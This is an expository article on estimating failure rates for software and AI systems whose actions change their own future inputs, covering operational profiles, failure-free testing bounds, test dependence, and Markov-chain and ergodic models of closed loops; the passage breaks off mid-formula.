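# Failure rates for AI systems whose actions change their own future inputs

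## What a software failure rate assumes about its inputs

Software reliability engineers estimate how often programs will fail in use. They express these estimates as failure rates, such as failures per thousand requests, per trip, or per hour of flight. Assessors of nuclear plants and aircraft have argued over such figures for decades, and researchers now want comparable ones for AI systems.

A software failure rate is the probability of failure over the inputs the software will meet. The usual methods treat those inputs as independent of what the software does. This assumption fits a reactor's emergency shutdown system, but it fits poorly when a system's actions change its later inputs. A recommender system's suggestions shape what its users click on next, and a trading program's orders move the prices it reads. An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks over many steps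 with software tools, may work in files it altered earlier. For systems like these, the failure rate may depend on what the system has done so far and how long it has been running.

### Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

Hardware parts wear out unpredictably, so it seems natural to give them a probability of failure. Software does not wear out, and a deterministic program given the same input in the same state returns the same output every time, right or wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that around 1980 some software experts thought it was meaningless to talk about a program's "reliability" because programs failed systematically.

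*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, gives two sources of uncertainty about when a program will fail. The assessor does not know which inputs trigger the program's faults or which inputs will arrive. Someone who knew both could predict when every failure would occur and would need no probabilities. Knowing all the faults would not be enough, because the assessor would still not know how often the inputs would trigger them.

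"Input" has to be a broad word for this to work. Littlewood and Strigini include everything that affects the outcome: sensor readings, the contents of memory, even the load on the computer. With a definition that broad, every input either always produces a failure or never does. (A language model that picks its words partly at random fits too, if the random numbers count as part of the input.)

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes software failure as a random process driven by inputs from an external system. Each input, together with the program's internal state, determines whether the program's answer is right or wrong, so all the randomness comes from the program's surroundings.

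### The operational profile and the pfd

A *demand* is one occasion on which a system has to do its job, such as one request, trip or task. A *failure* is a demand on which it does not deliver the service required. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that the system meets in use. Put these together and the *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from the profile:

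pfd = Σ P(x) · fail(x)

The sum runs over all possible demands x. P(x) is the probability of x under the profile, and fail(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise.

A fault adds to the failure rate in proportion to the probability of the inputs that trigger it, and these probabilities differ enormously. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2.

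The operational profile comes from John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the idea to a 1987 book he wrote with Iannino and Okumoto, which used it to make testing as realistic as possible so that reliability measurements would be realistic too. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, treat a program's inputs as random selections, some more frequent than others. Their simplest model, in which failures occur at a constant rate, requires both the software and its profile to stay unchanged. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, adds that developers could use the profile to decide which functions deserved the most work.

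Littlewood and Strigini report Musa's estimate that finding the operational profile took about two person-months for an average project with ten developers and 100,000 lines of code. The effort could be well worthwhile. On one AT&T telephone system, a fifth of the operations made up nine-tenths of the use, so the testers knew which operations to test first.

### What 4,602 demands without a failure can support

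Some software, such as a reactor's protection system, has to act only in emergencies. If testers draw demands at random from its operational profile and it passes every one, how many passes would justify claiming that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.001?

If the pfd were exactly 0.001, the system would pass one demand with probability 0.999, and n independent demands with probability 0.999ⁿ. That probability is 0.37 after 1,000 demands and falls to 0.01 after about 4,602. A system with a higher pfd would be even less likely to pass them all. So 4,602 demands without a failure support "pfd below 0.001" with 99% confidence, the figure that Bishop and colleagues give. They read the 99% as a degree of belief, which strictly requires some opinion about the pfd before testing starts. If the assessor begins by treating all values as equally likely, the probability that the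 pfd is above 0.001 after these tests is 0.999⁴⁶⁰³, which is still practically 0.01.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates how many failure-free demands are needed to show that software's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below p. The number is roughly 4.6/p at 99% confidence and 3/p at 95%, so showing a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many demands.

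The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s shows how much a factor of ten can matter in a reliability requirement. The main protection software was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 0.0001, and industry experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the safety case for the whole plant then found that 0.001 was sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Statistical testing after the licence was granted supported the 0.001 figure, according to Bishop and colleagues.

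The arithmetic depends on four assumptions. Multiplying 0.999 by itself is valid only if the demands are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. Leftover memory can break this independence, because a failure may corrupt the program's state and make another failure more likely. Littlewood and Strigini warn that positive correlation between test results makes the estimated pfd too low. Even a restart may not clear all the memory. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its working memory untouched at start-up to seed random numbers.

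The profile must also be the same in the tests and throughout later use. Ladkin and Littlewood require it to be "identical", not merely similar. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. A supplier's operating records will usually not contain that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will keep failing, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the records.

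The system must also stay unchanged, which for a machine-learning system means that its weights stay fixed. Some nuclear assessors treat any change as creating a new program, whose evaluation starts again from zero. There must also be what engineers call an *oracle*, a person or mechanism that recognises every failure without raising false alarms. A reactor trip is fairly easy to judge. For language models, Zhao points out that human raters disagree with one another and that AI judges can favour long answers or answers they wrote themselves.

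Butler and Finelli considered the case where the probability of failure per input changes during a mission. The assessor would then have to estimate that probability at each moment of interest, by putting the system into a random state typical of that moment and testing it there. They judged that estimating even a constant probability was infeasible for the systems they had in mind, which may fail no more than once in ten million hours.

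### How the mix of demands changes the rate

Suppose a customer-service assistant receives two kinds of demand. Easy ones make up 99% of the total, and it fails on one in 10,000 of them. The other 1% are hard, and it fails on one in 100. Its pfd is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

Now suppose that the assistant's curt replies leave customers half satisfied. They come back with longer and more tangled versions of the same complaint, until a fifth of all demands are hard. The pfd becomes

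0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0021

The code hasn't changed, and the assistant is no more likely to fail on either kind of demand than before. But it now fails about ten times as often overall, so the claim "pfd below 0.001" is no longer true.

A clean test record supports a weaker bound once hard demands become more common. Of 4,602 demands from the original profile, only about 46 would be hard. By the rule of 4.6/p, 46 clean demands show only that the pfd on hard demands is below 0.1. If the true figure were close to 0.1, a 20% share of hard demands would bring the overall pfd to about 0.02, twenty times the limit the testers had accepted. Hard demands also became twenty times as common, and in general the bound loosens by the largest factor by which any kind of demand has become more common. The test record gives no bound for a kind of demand that never occurred in the test profile,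 such as the input that switches on maintenance mode.

Assessors commonly use weighted sums like these. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring reliability separately for each mode of operation, such as launch and orbit for a spacecraft, and weighting the results by the time spent in each. If only the weights change, the assessor can recalculate the overall reliability without new tests.

In Zhao's example, which uses real scores, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, got 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Weighting the scores by task mix, a user with nine tasks like the first set for every one like the second would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%. These mixes are hypothetical, but they show why a single score for the model would mislead at least one of the two users.

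### Unknown, drifting and endogenous profiles

"The profile was wrong" can mean several things, and the remedy depends on which one is meant.

Sometimes a stable profile exists but the assessor has misjudged it. This is especially likely with new software, which has no records of use. Littlewood and Strigini observe that early guesses about how people will use an information system are often inaccurate because users find unforeseen uses for new functions. Better data helps, and a cautious assessor can calculate the pfd under every plausible profile and claim only the worst result.

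An operational profile can also drift for reasons that don't depend on the program, such as a factory switching to another product or a new tax law changing what people ask an advice service. The old failure rate then no longer applies, but engineers can estimate a new one by monitoring how often each kind of demand now occurs and reweighting the test results to match, at least if the tests covered the demands that have become common.

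Profiles of both these sorts are *exogenous*: they do not depend on how the system behaves. The customer-service assistant has an *endogenous* profile, one that the system's own behaviour helps to produce. The formula then needs a subscript f, for the program, in two places:

pfd(f) = Σ P_f(x) · fail_f(x)

With an exogenous profile, an engineer can compare two versions of a program by running both on the same recorded inputs. If the profile is endogenous, the recording contains demands that the old version helped cause, and the new version may cause different ones. A repair can make the system better at every kind of demand and still raise its pfd. If the assistant improved on hard complaints from one failure in 100 to one in 125, and customers then brought it twenty times as many of them, it would fail more often overall. The loop can also help, since more thorough answers might leave fewer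 hard complaints to deal with.

If hard demands rise from 1% to 20%, logs alone will not show whether a new law or the assistant caused the rise. An experiment can separate the two causes by giving some customers a different version of the assistant and checking whether the mix of their demands also changes, provided the groups do not influence each other.

If an endogenous profile has stopped changing and the program stays frozen, the assessor can sample from it as from any other profile, even though the program helped to create it. For example, users may change their habits once, when a new program arrives, and then settle down. Assessment is harder when the probabilities for the thousandth demand still depend on how the previous 999 went.

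Researchers disagree about how much of the classical method survives in that case. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) holds that for AI agents there is "no fixed demand distribution against which to integrate a failure rate". Zhao thinks the old concepts still apply and only the modelling gets harder, but leaves for further research a full treatment of agents, whose earlier actions change the conditions they meet later. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the distribution need not be over single requests. An engineer could count a whole mission as one demand, or show that the system and its surroundings settle into a stationary distribution, one that stays the same from step to step. With either approach, the failure rate is meaningful only if there is a distribution against which to state it.

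## How reliability engineers test software that acts on its own inputs

For decades, engineers have tested control software whose actions affect its own inputs. An autopilot reads the aircraft's attitude and moves the control surfaces, and a fraction of a second later it reads an attitude that its own commands helped produce. Littlewood and Strigini treated such loops as an ordinary testing problem in their 1997 manual, and their remedies are still a good place to start.

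### Protection systems and control systems

A reactor's protection system acts only in emergencies, and a long time may pass between demands. Littlewood and Strigini think it reasonable to treat such demands as independent draws from a single distribution.

In every cycle, a flight control system reads its sensors and sends instructions to the actuators. Each reading depends partly on earlier instructions and is very similar to the previous reading, because an aircraft cannot move far in one cycle. Littlewood and Strigini describe the software's execution as a *trajectory* through the space of possible inputs. They often count the whole trajectory, or a long stretch of it, as one input. If that input covers 100 cycles and the software reads two variables in each, it is a single point in a 200-dimensional space.

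A single cycle is a poor unit of testing because failures cluster. The inputs that trigger a fault tend to lie close together, so if one cycle's input triggers a fault, the next cycle's input probably will too.

For a reactor control system that also has a protection function, Littlewood and Strigini would state a failure rate over time for the control function and a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for the protection function.

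### A whole mission as one demand

The simplest remedy is to treat a longer stretch of operation as a single demand. For software that runs for a limited time and whose operations are each closely tied to the one before, Littlewood and Strigini recommend that each test run cover a whole mission or a whole phase of one.

The feedback then takes place inside the demand. The tester draws the starting conditions and outside disturbances, such as wind, with the right frequencies, and the loop produces all the later inputs. In the pfd formula, x now stands for everything that enters the mission from outside. The distribution of x no longer depends on the program, even though most of the readings during the mission do.

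Counting missions also avoids the error of calculating the mission failure rate from single cycles as if they failed independently. Suppose a mission lasts 1,000 cycles and one cycle in 100,000 fails. If failures were independent, about 1% of missions would contain one. If failures come in bursts of ten, only about 0.1% of missions do, so assuming independence overstates the mission failure rate about tenfold. Correlation between the tests themselves has the opposite effect, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that when both are present the prediction can be wrong in either direction.

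The failure figure that matters depends on what a failure does. In one example, a program runs on a spacecraft during a long mission. If each failed cycle loses one photograph, the owner needs the average rate of failed cycles. If the first failure destroys the craft, the owner needs the time to the first burst of failures. If the craft can survive a short burst, the owner needs to know how often bursts occur and how long they last.

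But missions take a long time, so testers can run fewer of them. Even a modest number can be useful. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a synchronisation bug that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch would have shown up in more than one mission in 100. By the rule of 4.6/p, about 460 realistic missions without a failure would have given 99% confidence that the software had no problem that occurred that often.

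Testing with only a few long runs is also risky because there may be two kinds of mission, one with a high failure rate and one with a low rate, that nobody knows how to tell apart. The few runs may all happen to be of the same kind.

### Renewal points and the telephone switch

Test runs can be shorter if the system's operation contains *renewal points*, moments after which the process no longer depends on what came before. Resetting the software may create one, but Littlewood and Strigini add that the inputs after the reset must also be independent of the inputs before it. For example, restarting an autopilot during a dive clears its memory, but the aircraft is still diving, so the new inputs depend on the earlier ones.

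Nuclear protection systems meet the condition fairly well. Such a system normally resets after shutting the reactor down, so the software always starts from the same state (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*). This supports treating the 5,000 simulated demands in the Sizewell B tests as 5,000 separate pieces of evidence.

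A telephone switch is much harder to test. Every call changes the switch's records of which lines are busy and what each customer owes. An event in one town causes a surge of calls to that town. Calls also lead to more calls, because someone who has just been called is more likely to call somebody else. Testers could reset the switch between calls, but that would put it in an unrealistic state. The best way to get it into a realistic state may be to run it under load for a while.

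Littlewood and Strigini describe how testers can greatly reduce the work of testing a telephone exchange, where one call can affect later ones. The number that one caller dials is unlikely to determine whether the next call fails. Most effects of a call on later ones are brief, so two calls far apart in time behave almost independently. Testers can also create a separate profile for unusual conditions, such as a flood of calls to one town.

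The case for sampling calls assumes that each call stops affecting the switch fairly quickly. Littlewood and Strigini want evidence that such assumptions hold for the particular switch being tested. An engineer might, for instance, inspect the design and confirm that the end of a call completely overwrites the data the call used.

### Why recordings lose their value

If an older control system already runs a plant, testers can record its sensor readings and feed them to the new software. The inputs are realistic, and the old system's outputs roughly show what the correct outputs should be. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this method when the two systems behave alike. Otherwise, the new software would give the plant "a new, different statistical distribution of trajectories", which the recording would not represent.

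Suppose an old thermostat let a room swing between 18 and 24 degrees, and a new one would hold it between 20 and 22. A recording made under the old thermostat includes many temperatures that the new one would rarely allow. The recorded temperatures also don't change when the new thermostat turns the heating on during the replay. Running both thermostats side by side in the real building has the same weakness for as long as the old one controls the heating.

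Littlewood and Strigini note that users, too, may work quite differently once a new version of the software makes one sequence of commands easier than another.

A simulator that reacts to the software's outputs removes this problem. To test a missile's control software, engineers can calculate the missile's response to each command from the laws of ballistics and rocket combustion, and sample wind and turbulence from measured distributions. The method works even for the first system of its kind. Testers can also check the requirement that matters, such as whether the temperature stayed within its limits, instead of comparing the software's outputs with a design document.

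But if a simulator's builders misunderstood the plant in the same way as the software's designers, the tests cannot reveal the resulting fault. Small differences between the simulator and the plant can also matter. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a simulator that runs slower than real time. Messages that would arrive together in the real plant arrive one by one in the tests, so the software seldom has to choose between them.

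### Thirty days of air conditioning in thirty hours

In *Using Simulation to Quantify the Reliability of Control Software*, Nutaro and Ozmen (2019) tested real air-conditioning control software in a simulated building with four zones. The software is designed to keep each zone near its set temperature while running no more than two units at once, which limits peak electricity demand.

The complete software, including its operating system, ran on an emulated computer, a program that imitates computer hardware. The software exchanged messages with simulated thermostats. A mathematical model of the building calculated how temperatures responded to the cooling, sunshine and outdoor air, using Chicago weather records from summer 2013. When the software switched on a cooling unit, the zone cooled, and later readings showed the drop.

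Nutaro and Ozmen ran the system for 10, 20 and 30 simulated days. The 30-day run took 1.25 days of real time, about 24 times faster than a run in the actual building, partly because the emulator can jump ahead whenever the software is idle. The table gives the share of time the software missed each of its goals, and converts that share into days.

| Length of run | Some zone over 1 degree too warm | In days | More than two units running | In days |
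|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8.4% | 0.84 | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| 20 days | 5.6% | 1.11 | 0.7% | 0.14 |
| 30 days | 3.7% | 1.12 | 0.5% | 0.14 |

The number of days with trouble hardly changes between the 20-day run and the 30-day run. If the longer runs began with the same ten days as the shortest, as the description of the tests suggests, most of the trouble came early and the last ten days added almost none. In that case, the percentages fall mainly because the longer runs include more trouble-free days.

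Nutaro and Ozmen give 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±0.1 percentage points for the temperature figures, and the drop from 8.4% to 3.7% is more than forty times that margin. Intervals that narrow come from treating the once-a-second readings as independent, which they aren't, because a room's temperature barely changes in a second. Simulating many different summers and counting each as one demand would give a better interval.

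The larger claim in their work is an extrapolation. If a system fails on average once in μ hours, and testers run n copies at s times real speed, the first failure should take about

μ / (s · n) hours

to appear. Consider a ten-hour mission with a failure probability of one in ten million, which makes μ about 100 million hours. With 10,000 copies running at ten times real speed, the wait is 1,000 hours, or 42 days. Butler and Finelli had judged such testing infeasible, and Nutaro and Ozmen conclude that supercomputers may now make it feasible for some applications. At one failure in a billion missions the wait would still be more than 11 years.

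The average wait for one failure is 42 days. By the 4.6/p rule, claiming the same failure rate with 99% confidence would take about 190 days without a failure. The speed-up also depends on the software often being idle, and a program that computes constantly could run slower than real time in the emulator's skipping mode.

Making the test conditions accurate is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Littlewood and Strigini observe that small inaccuracies in these conditions may matter little for a claim of one failure in a thousand but can invalidate a claim of one in a million. If a building model left out a rare but harmful condition, that condition would be missing from all 10,000 copies.

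### A bound for when the mix of demands changes

A test record with no failures supports a weaker bound on the failure rate once the mix of demands changes, as it did for the customer-service assistant. Bishop and Povyakalo derived the general rule for this bound.

Sort the demands into classes. Class i has had nᵢ tests without a failure, makes up a share pᵢ of the demands in use, and has an unknown pfd of qᵢ. The probability of passing every test is the product of the terms (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ, which is never more than exp(−Σ nᵢqᵢ). For a confidence level of 1 − α, the assessor rules out every combination of pfds that would make the clean record less likely than α. All the combinations that remain satisfy

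Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/α)

The overall pfd in use is Σ pᵢqᵢ. Each term of this sum equals (pᵢ/nᵢ) · nᵢqᵢ, and replacing every ratio pᵢ/nᵢ by the largest of them can only increase the total. Therefore

pfd ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) · ln(1/α)

At 99% confidence, ln(1/α) is 4.6. If the N tests have the same mix of classes as actual use, every ratio equals 1/N and the bound is the usual 4.6/N. Otherwise, the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use determines the bound for the whole system.

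Their worked example has 3,000 clean tests in five classes, which support a pfd below 0.001 at 95% confidence. One class makes up only 0.2% of the expected demands and so received six tests. Suppose its share in use turns out to be 10.2%. The largest ratio is now 0.102/6, and multiplying by ln(20), about 3.0, gives a bound of 0.051. The claim has become 51 times weaker because of the class that the testers had least reason to worry about. (An exact calculation gives 0.040, so the simple formula errs on the safe side.)

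Relatively few extra tests can fix this. With 300 more tests in the rare class, a rise of ten percentage points in any one class would loosen the original bound by at most a factor of about 2.3. With 300 more in every class, 1,500 in all, the original bound would still hold after any such rise.

The derivation does not depend on why the mix changed, so it also covers a mix that the program itself has altered, provided the testers can set an upper limit on each class's share. If any class might grow to fill the whole profile, each one needs the full 4,600 or so tests to support a pfd below 0.001 at 99% confidence, or about 230,000 tests for 50 classes.

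The bound assumes that the pfd within each class stays the same. The formula can allow for a curt customer-service assistant making complaints more frequent, but if the assistant makes each complaint harder to resolve, the old tests of that class no longer apply.

### What doubt about independence costs

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if the assessor is not quite sure of this assumption.

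Reliability engineers use a model with two parameters, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one failed. λ equals the pfd when the tests are independent, but when λ is larger than the pfd, failures cluster, and so do successes.

Suppose the pfd is 0.001 and λ is 0.9, so that failures come in bursts of ten on average. After a success, the next demand fails with a probability of about 0.0001. The system would pass 4,602 tests in a row about 63% of the time, compared with 1% if the tests were independent. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 46,000 tests.

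In the extreme case, λ is 1 and every test has the same result as the first. A system with a pfd of 0.1 then has a 90% chance of passing them all, however many are run. A closed loop could come close to this if the software starts in an easy region and keeps the plant there for the whole test.

The assessor doesn't know λ, so Salako and Zhao use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in their 2011 paper. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than the complete probability distribution for the pfd that ordinary Bayesian inference requires before testing starts. The result is the lowest confidence, after the tests, under any distribution that fits those beliefs.

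Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who wants to support the claim that a program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.0001. Before testing, the assessor is 75% sure that the pfd is no worse than 0.00001 and gives a 5% probability to positive dependence between tests. Under the paper's formula, confidence in the claim rises to about 90% after some 35,000 tests without a failure, then falls, and is below 0.1% after a million.

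Passing more tests can reduce confidence in a system, because a longer run of successes more strongly suggests that the tests were all, in effect, the same test. If the tests are independent, even a good system, with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of exactly 0.00001, has only about a 0.00005 probability of passing a million in a row. If the tests are perfectly correlated, a system with a pfd just above 0.0001 would pass them all with a probability of 0.9999.

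Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the bound on the pfd. In another of their examples, 100,000 tests without a failure support a pfd below 0.000047 at 99% confidence if the assessor is certain of independence. If the assessor instead assigns a prior probability of 0.35% to positive dependence, the bound becomes 0.1, about 2,000 times weaker.

These figures are a worst case, because the calculation assumes the highest pfd for the good system that the stated belief allows, and the strongest possible dependence. An assessor who could justify a more specific belief would lose less confidence. If the 75% belief were that the software has no faults at all, confidence in the example above would rise towards about 94% and stay there. A few failures can also help in the long run, because a mix of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation.

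Usually, though, the assessor needs another kind of evidence, showing that the tests were not all easy and that the oracle did not miss failures. A real reset between tests would also be good evidence against dependence.

The model is limited because each result can depend only on the one before and the pfd stays constant over time. Salako and Zhao say that if the probability of failure changes over time, assessors should replace the pfd with the probability of running without failure for some future period. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the most cautious value for one such probability, that of handling the next m demands correctly. They treat demands as independent but caution that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

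### Conditions that a general-purpose system may not meet

Treating a mission as one demand works only if the mission ends, as a taxi ride does, or a single request to a chatbot that keeps no memory of it. An assistant that keeps notes about its users between sessions has no obvious last session. A tester could count a year of use as one mission, but would then need about 460 failure-free years to support a failure probability below 1% per year. Running many copies would shorten the wait only if the copies did not affect the same people.

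A reset has to restore the environment as well as the software. This is easy in a test laboratory, where an engineer can return a computer and all its files to a saved state before each run. In use, nobody restores a customer's files to the way they were before the system edited them, so tests that always begin from a clean state cover only the start of the trajectory. A system that slowly makes its environment harder to work in could pass them all.

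A simulation must accurately model how the environment reacts, and for many general-purpose systems much of the environment is people. No equation predicts a customer's next message the way ballistics predicts a missile's path. Littlewood and Strigini suggest recording users of earlier systems, interviewing experts, or having a sample of real users try the software. Real users are slow, and some are expensive. The manual notes that computer game fans might test software for free, but a sample of senior executives usually costs too much. Recordings are least useful when the new system offers something people have never had before.

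Testers can check a simulator by comparing its trajectories with real ones. For a spacecraft, they might compare simulated pointing errors with those known to occur under the same control laws. A new general-purpose system has no real trajectories for comparison until people start using it, and those trajectories then reflect people's reactions to that version.

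## When a system and its environment settle into a stable pattern

When a system's work has no natural end, testers can model the system and its users together as a single random process and calculate the share of time it spends in each kind of situation. If those shares settle down, testers can use them in place of a fixed operational profile, and the closed loop has a long-run failure rate.

### One chain for the system and its surroundings

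A *Markov chain* is the simplest such model. At each demand the loop is in one *state*, then moves to another or stays where it is. P(s, t) is the probability of a *transition* from state s to state t. This probability may depend on s, but not on how the loop reached s. The state must therefore include everything that affects what happens next, such as the system's memory, the files it works on and the patience of its users. The transition probabilities must also stay constant. Retraining would change them, so the system has to be frozen.

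*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that a frozen language model that keeps reading its own output, with no outside input, is a Markov chain with a finite, though enormous, number of states. The state is the text in the model's context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once. For an agent, the state would also have to include its files and whatever its tools return.

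Nobody can list all those states, so engineers group similar ones together, and the groups may not form a Markov chain even if the original states did. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes software that checks whether they do. The software sorts the steps of recorded agent runs into groups and counts the moves between them. It then tests whether knowing the previous group, as well as the present one, improves the prediction of the next. It also compares the predicted and observed times to success, which can reveal transition probabilities that change during a run. On seven sets of runs from controlled simulations, the chain fitted to half the runs predicted, to within 0.053, the share of the other half that would succeed within a given number of steps. An error of that size matters little for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, but it is too large for estimating a failure rate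 of one in a thousand.

### The ergodic theorem

A *stationary distribution* π gives each state a probability, and one more step of the chain leaves all these probabilities unchanged:

π(t) = Σ π(s) · P(s, t)

The sum runs over all states s. Every chain with finitely many states has at least one stationary distribution. It has exactly one if the loop can get from every state to every other, perhaps in many steps. In a chain with infinitely many states, the average time to return to a state must also be finite.

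Under these conditions the loop is *ergodic*, and its long-run averages are the same whatever its starting point. The ergodic theorem, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state it, concerns the share of time that the chain spends in each state. If Nₛ(n) is the number of visits to state s in n steps, then Nₛ(n)/n tends to π(s) with probability 1. Let q(s) be the probability of failure on a demand that arrives in state s. The number of failures per demand then tends to

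r = Σ π(s) · q(s)

This is the pfd formula with states in place of demands and the stationary distribution in place of the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar sum for a program made of modules, in which each module's failure rate is weighted by the share of time the program spends running it. They add that engineers can usually measure those shares much faster and more cheaply than the failure rates, because failures are rare.

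The share of time a system spends in each state can settle even if the system never stops switching between states. In an example from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Markov chains*, a chain with two states switches at every step. It spends half its time in each, but its state at step 1,000 still depends on where it started. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes similar behavior in a language model. Models were given a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up alternating between "attitude" and "discipline", so a tester who looked at every second output would have seen only one of the two.

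### A calm state and a strained state

In a worked example, the customer-service assistant fails on a demand with probability 0.0001 when its customers are calm and 0.01 when they are strained. On each demand, the assistant's curt replies turn calm customers into strained ones with probability 0.001, and strained customers calm down again with probability 0.01.

In the long run, the loop must enter the strained state as often as it leaves it:

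π(calm) · 0.001 = π(strained) · 0.01

So the calm share is ten times the strained share, which makes them 10/11 and 1/11. The long-run failure rate is

10/11 · 0.0001 + 1/11 · 0.01 = 0.001

On average, a calm spell lasts 1,000 demands and contains 0.1 failures, while a strained spell lasts 100 demands and contains one. The long-run failure rate is therefore one per 1,000 demands, which is ten times the calm rate even though customers are calm 91% of the time.

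If the assistant starts with calm customers, the probability that they are strained n demands later is

(1 − 0.989ⁿ) / 11

The number 0.989 is 1 − 0.001 − 0.01, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. *Ergodic Theory of Markov and Related Processes*, a set of online notes, explains that in finite chains that settle, this eigenvalue generally determines how fast the influence of the starting state fades. Here the influence halves about every 63 demands, and the failure rate takes about 200 demands to come within 10% of its long-run value.

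Suppose the testers restore the calm state after every 20 demands. Less than 1% of their test demands will involve strained customers, and they will measure a failure rate of about 0.0002, a fifth of the true long-run rate. If they run 4,602 demands this way, the assistant has a 43% chance of passing them all. The chance would be 1% if the demands were independent and the pfd were 0.001.

One continuous run of 4,602 demands is a better test, but the assistant would still pass it about 7% of the time. Most failures happen in strained spells, and a run of that length contains only about four such spells.

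Bishop and Povyakalo's bound for a changed mix of demands gives a conservative interpretation of the reset tests. Only about 41 of the 4,602 demands would involve strained customers, so a test with no failures supports a long-run failure rate below about 0.01, not 0.001. To support 0.001, the testers need about 418 of the 4,602 demands to involve strained customers. They could reach that number by starting some tests in the strained state, if they know how to create it.

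### Loops with several long-run patterns

If parts of the chain cannot be reached from one another, there may be several stationary distributions. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a satellite in which any early subsystem failures determine the commands it receives for the rest of its mission. Each possible history is steady once under way, but the histories differ, so observing one satellite for years cannot replace observing many.

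The assistant might be installed at 110 sites, where the first few weeks determine whether each site's customers are permanently calm or strained. If 100 sites end up calm and ten strained, the average failure rate across the fleet is still 0.001, but no individual site fails at that rate. In 10,000 demands, a calm site has about one failure and a strained site about 100, whereas each site in the earlier example would have about ten.

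According to Littlewood and Strigini, a supplier can use the average to predict the total cost of failures across all its customers, but an average profile is "useless" for a dangerous plant that needs its own licence. An assessor can't tell from one site's log, however long and steady, whether failure rates differ between sites. The assessor has to compare several sites, or start several copies of the system in different conditions and check whether their failure rates converge.

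### How a controller can destroy ergodicity

Control theorists including Jakub Mareček and Robert Shorten have studied when loops between automated systems and people are ergodic, out of an interest in fairness. Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) propose in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* that an AI system should have "equal impact", meaning that each user's outcomes have the same long-run average, whatever the starting conditions. Users can be compared this way only if those averages exist, and a long-run failure rate also requires that a long-run average exist.

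In *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles*, Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2018) examined a controller that shares out a limited resource. It broadcasts a signal, such as a price, and each person responds with some randomness. The controller receives only a smoothed total of their use and adjusts the signal to keep that total on target. Many industrial controllers do this by *integral action*, which means they keep a running sum of past errors, so even a small persistent error eventually produces a strong correction.

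Fioravanti and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a loop with integral action cannot reach the same long-run pattern from every starting point. In their example, the errors are always multiples of 0.5 and the signal changes in multiples of 0.05, so a signal that starts at 50 can never take the same value as one that starts at 50.01.

The example also contains a much larger effect than the permanent difference of 0.01, which might not matter to anyone. Ten people share a resource that five should be using at any time. When the signal is well above 5, each of the first five people uses the resource with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.03. When the signal is well below 1, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.98. Both arrangements average exactly five users, so the controller has no error to correct, and an engineer who monitored only the total would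 see nothing wrong. In 2,000 simulations, whether the first person usually got the resource depended on whether the controller had started at 50 or −50.

A controller whose running sum shrinks by 1% at each step fixed the problem. The starting value then no longer mattered, but the total had a small permanent error.

A leak works because it makes the loop *contract*. Take two copies of the loop in different states, x and y, and subject both to the same random event m, which moves them to Fₘ(x) and Fₘ(y). The loop contracts on average if there is a number C below 1 such that, for every pair of states,

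Σ pₘ · |Fₘ(x) − Fₘ(y)| / |x − y| < C

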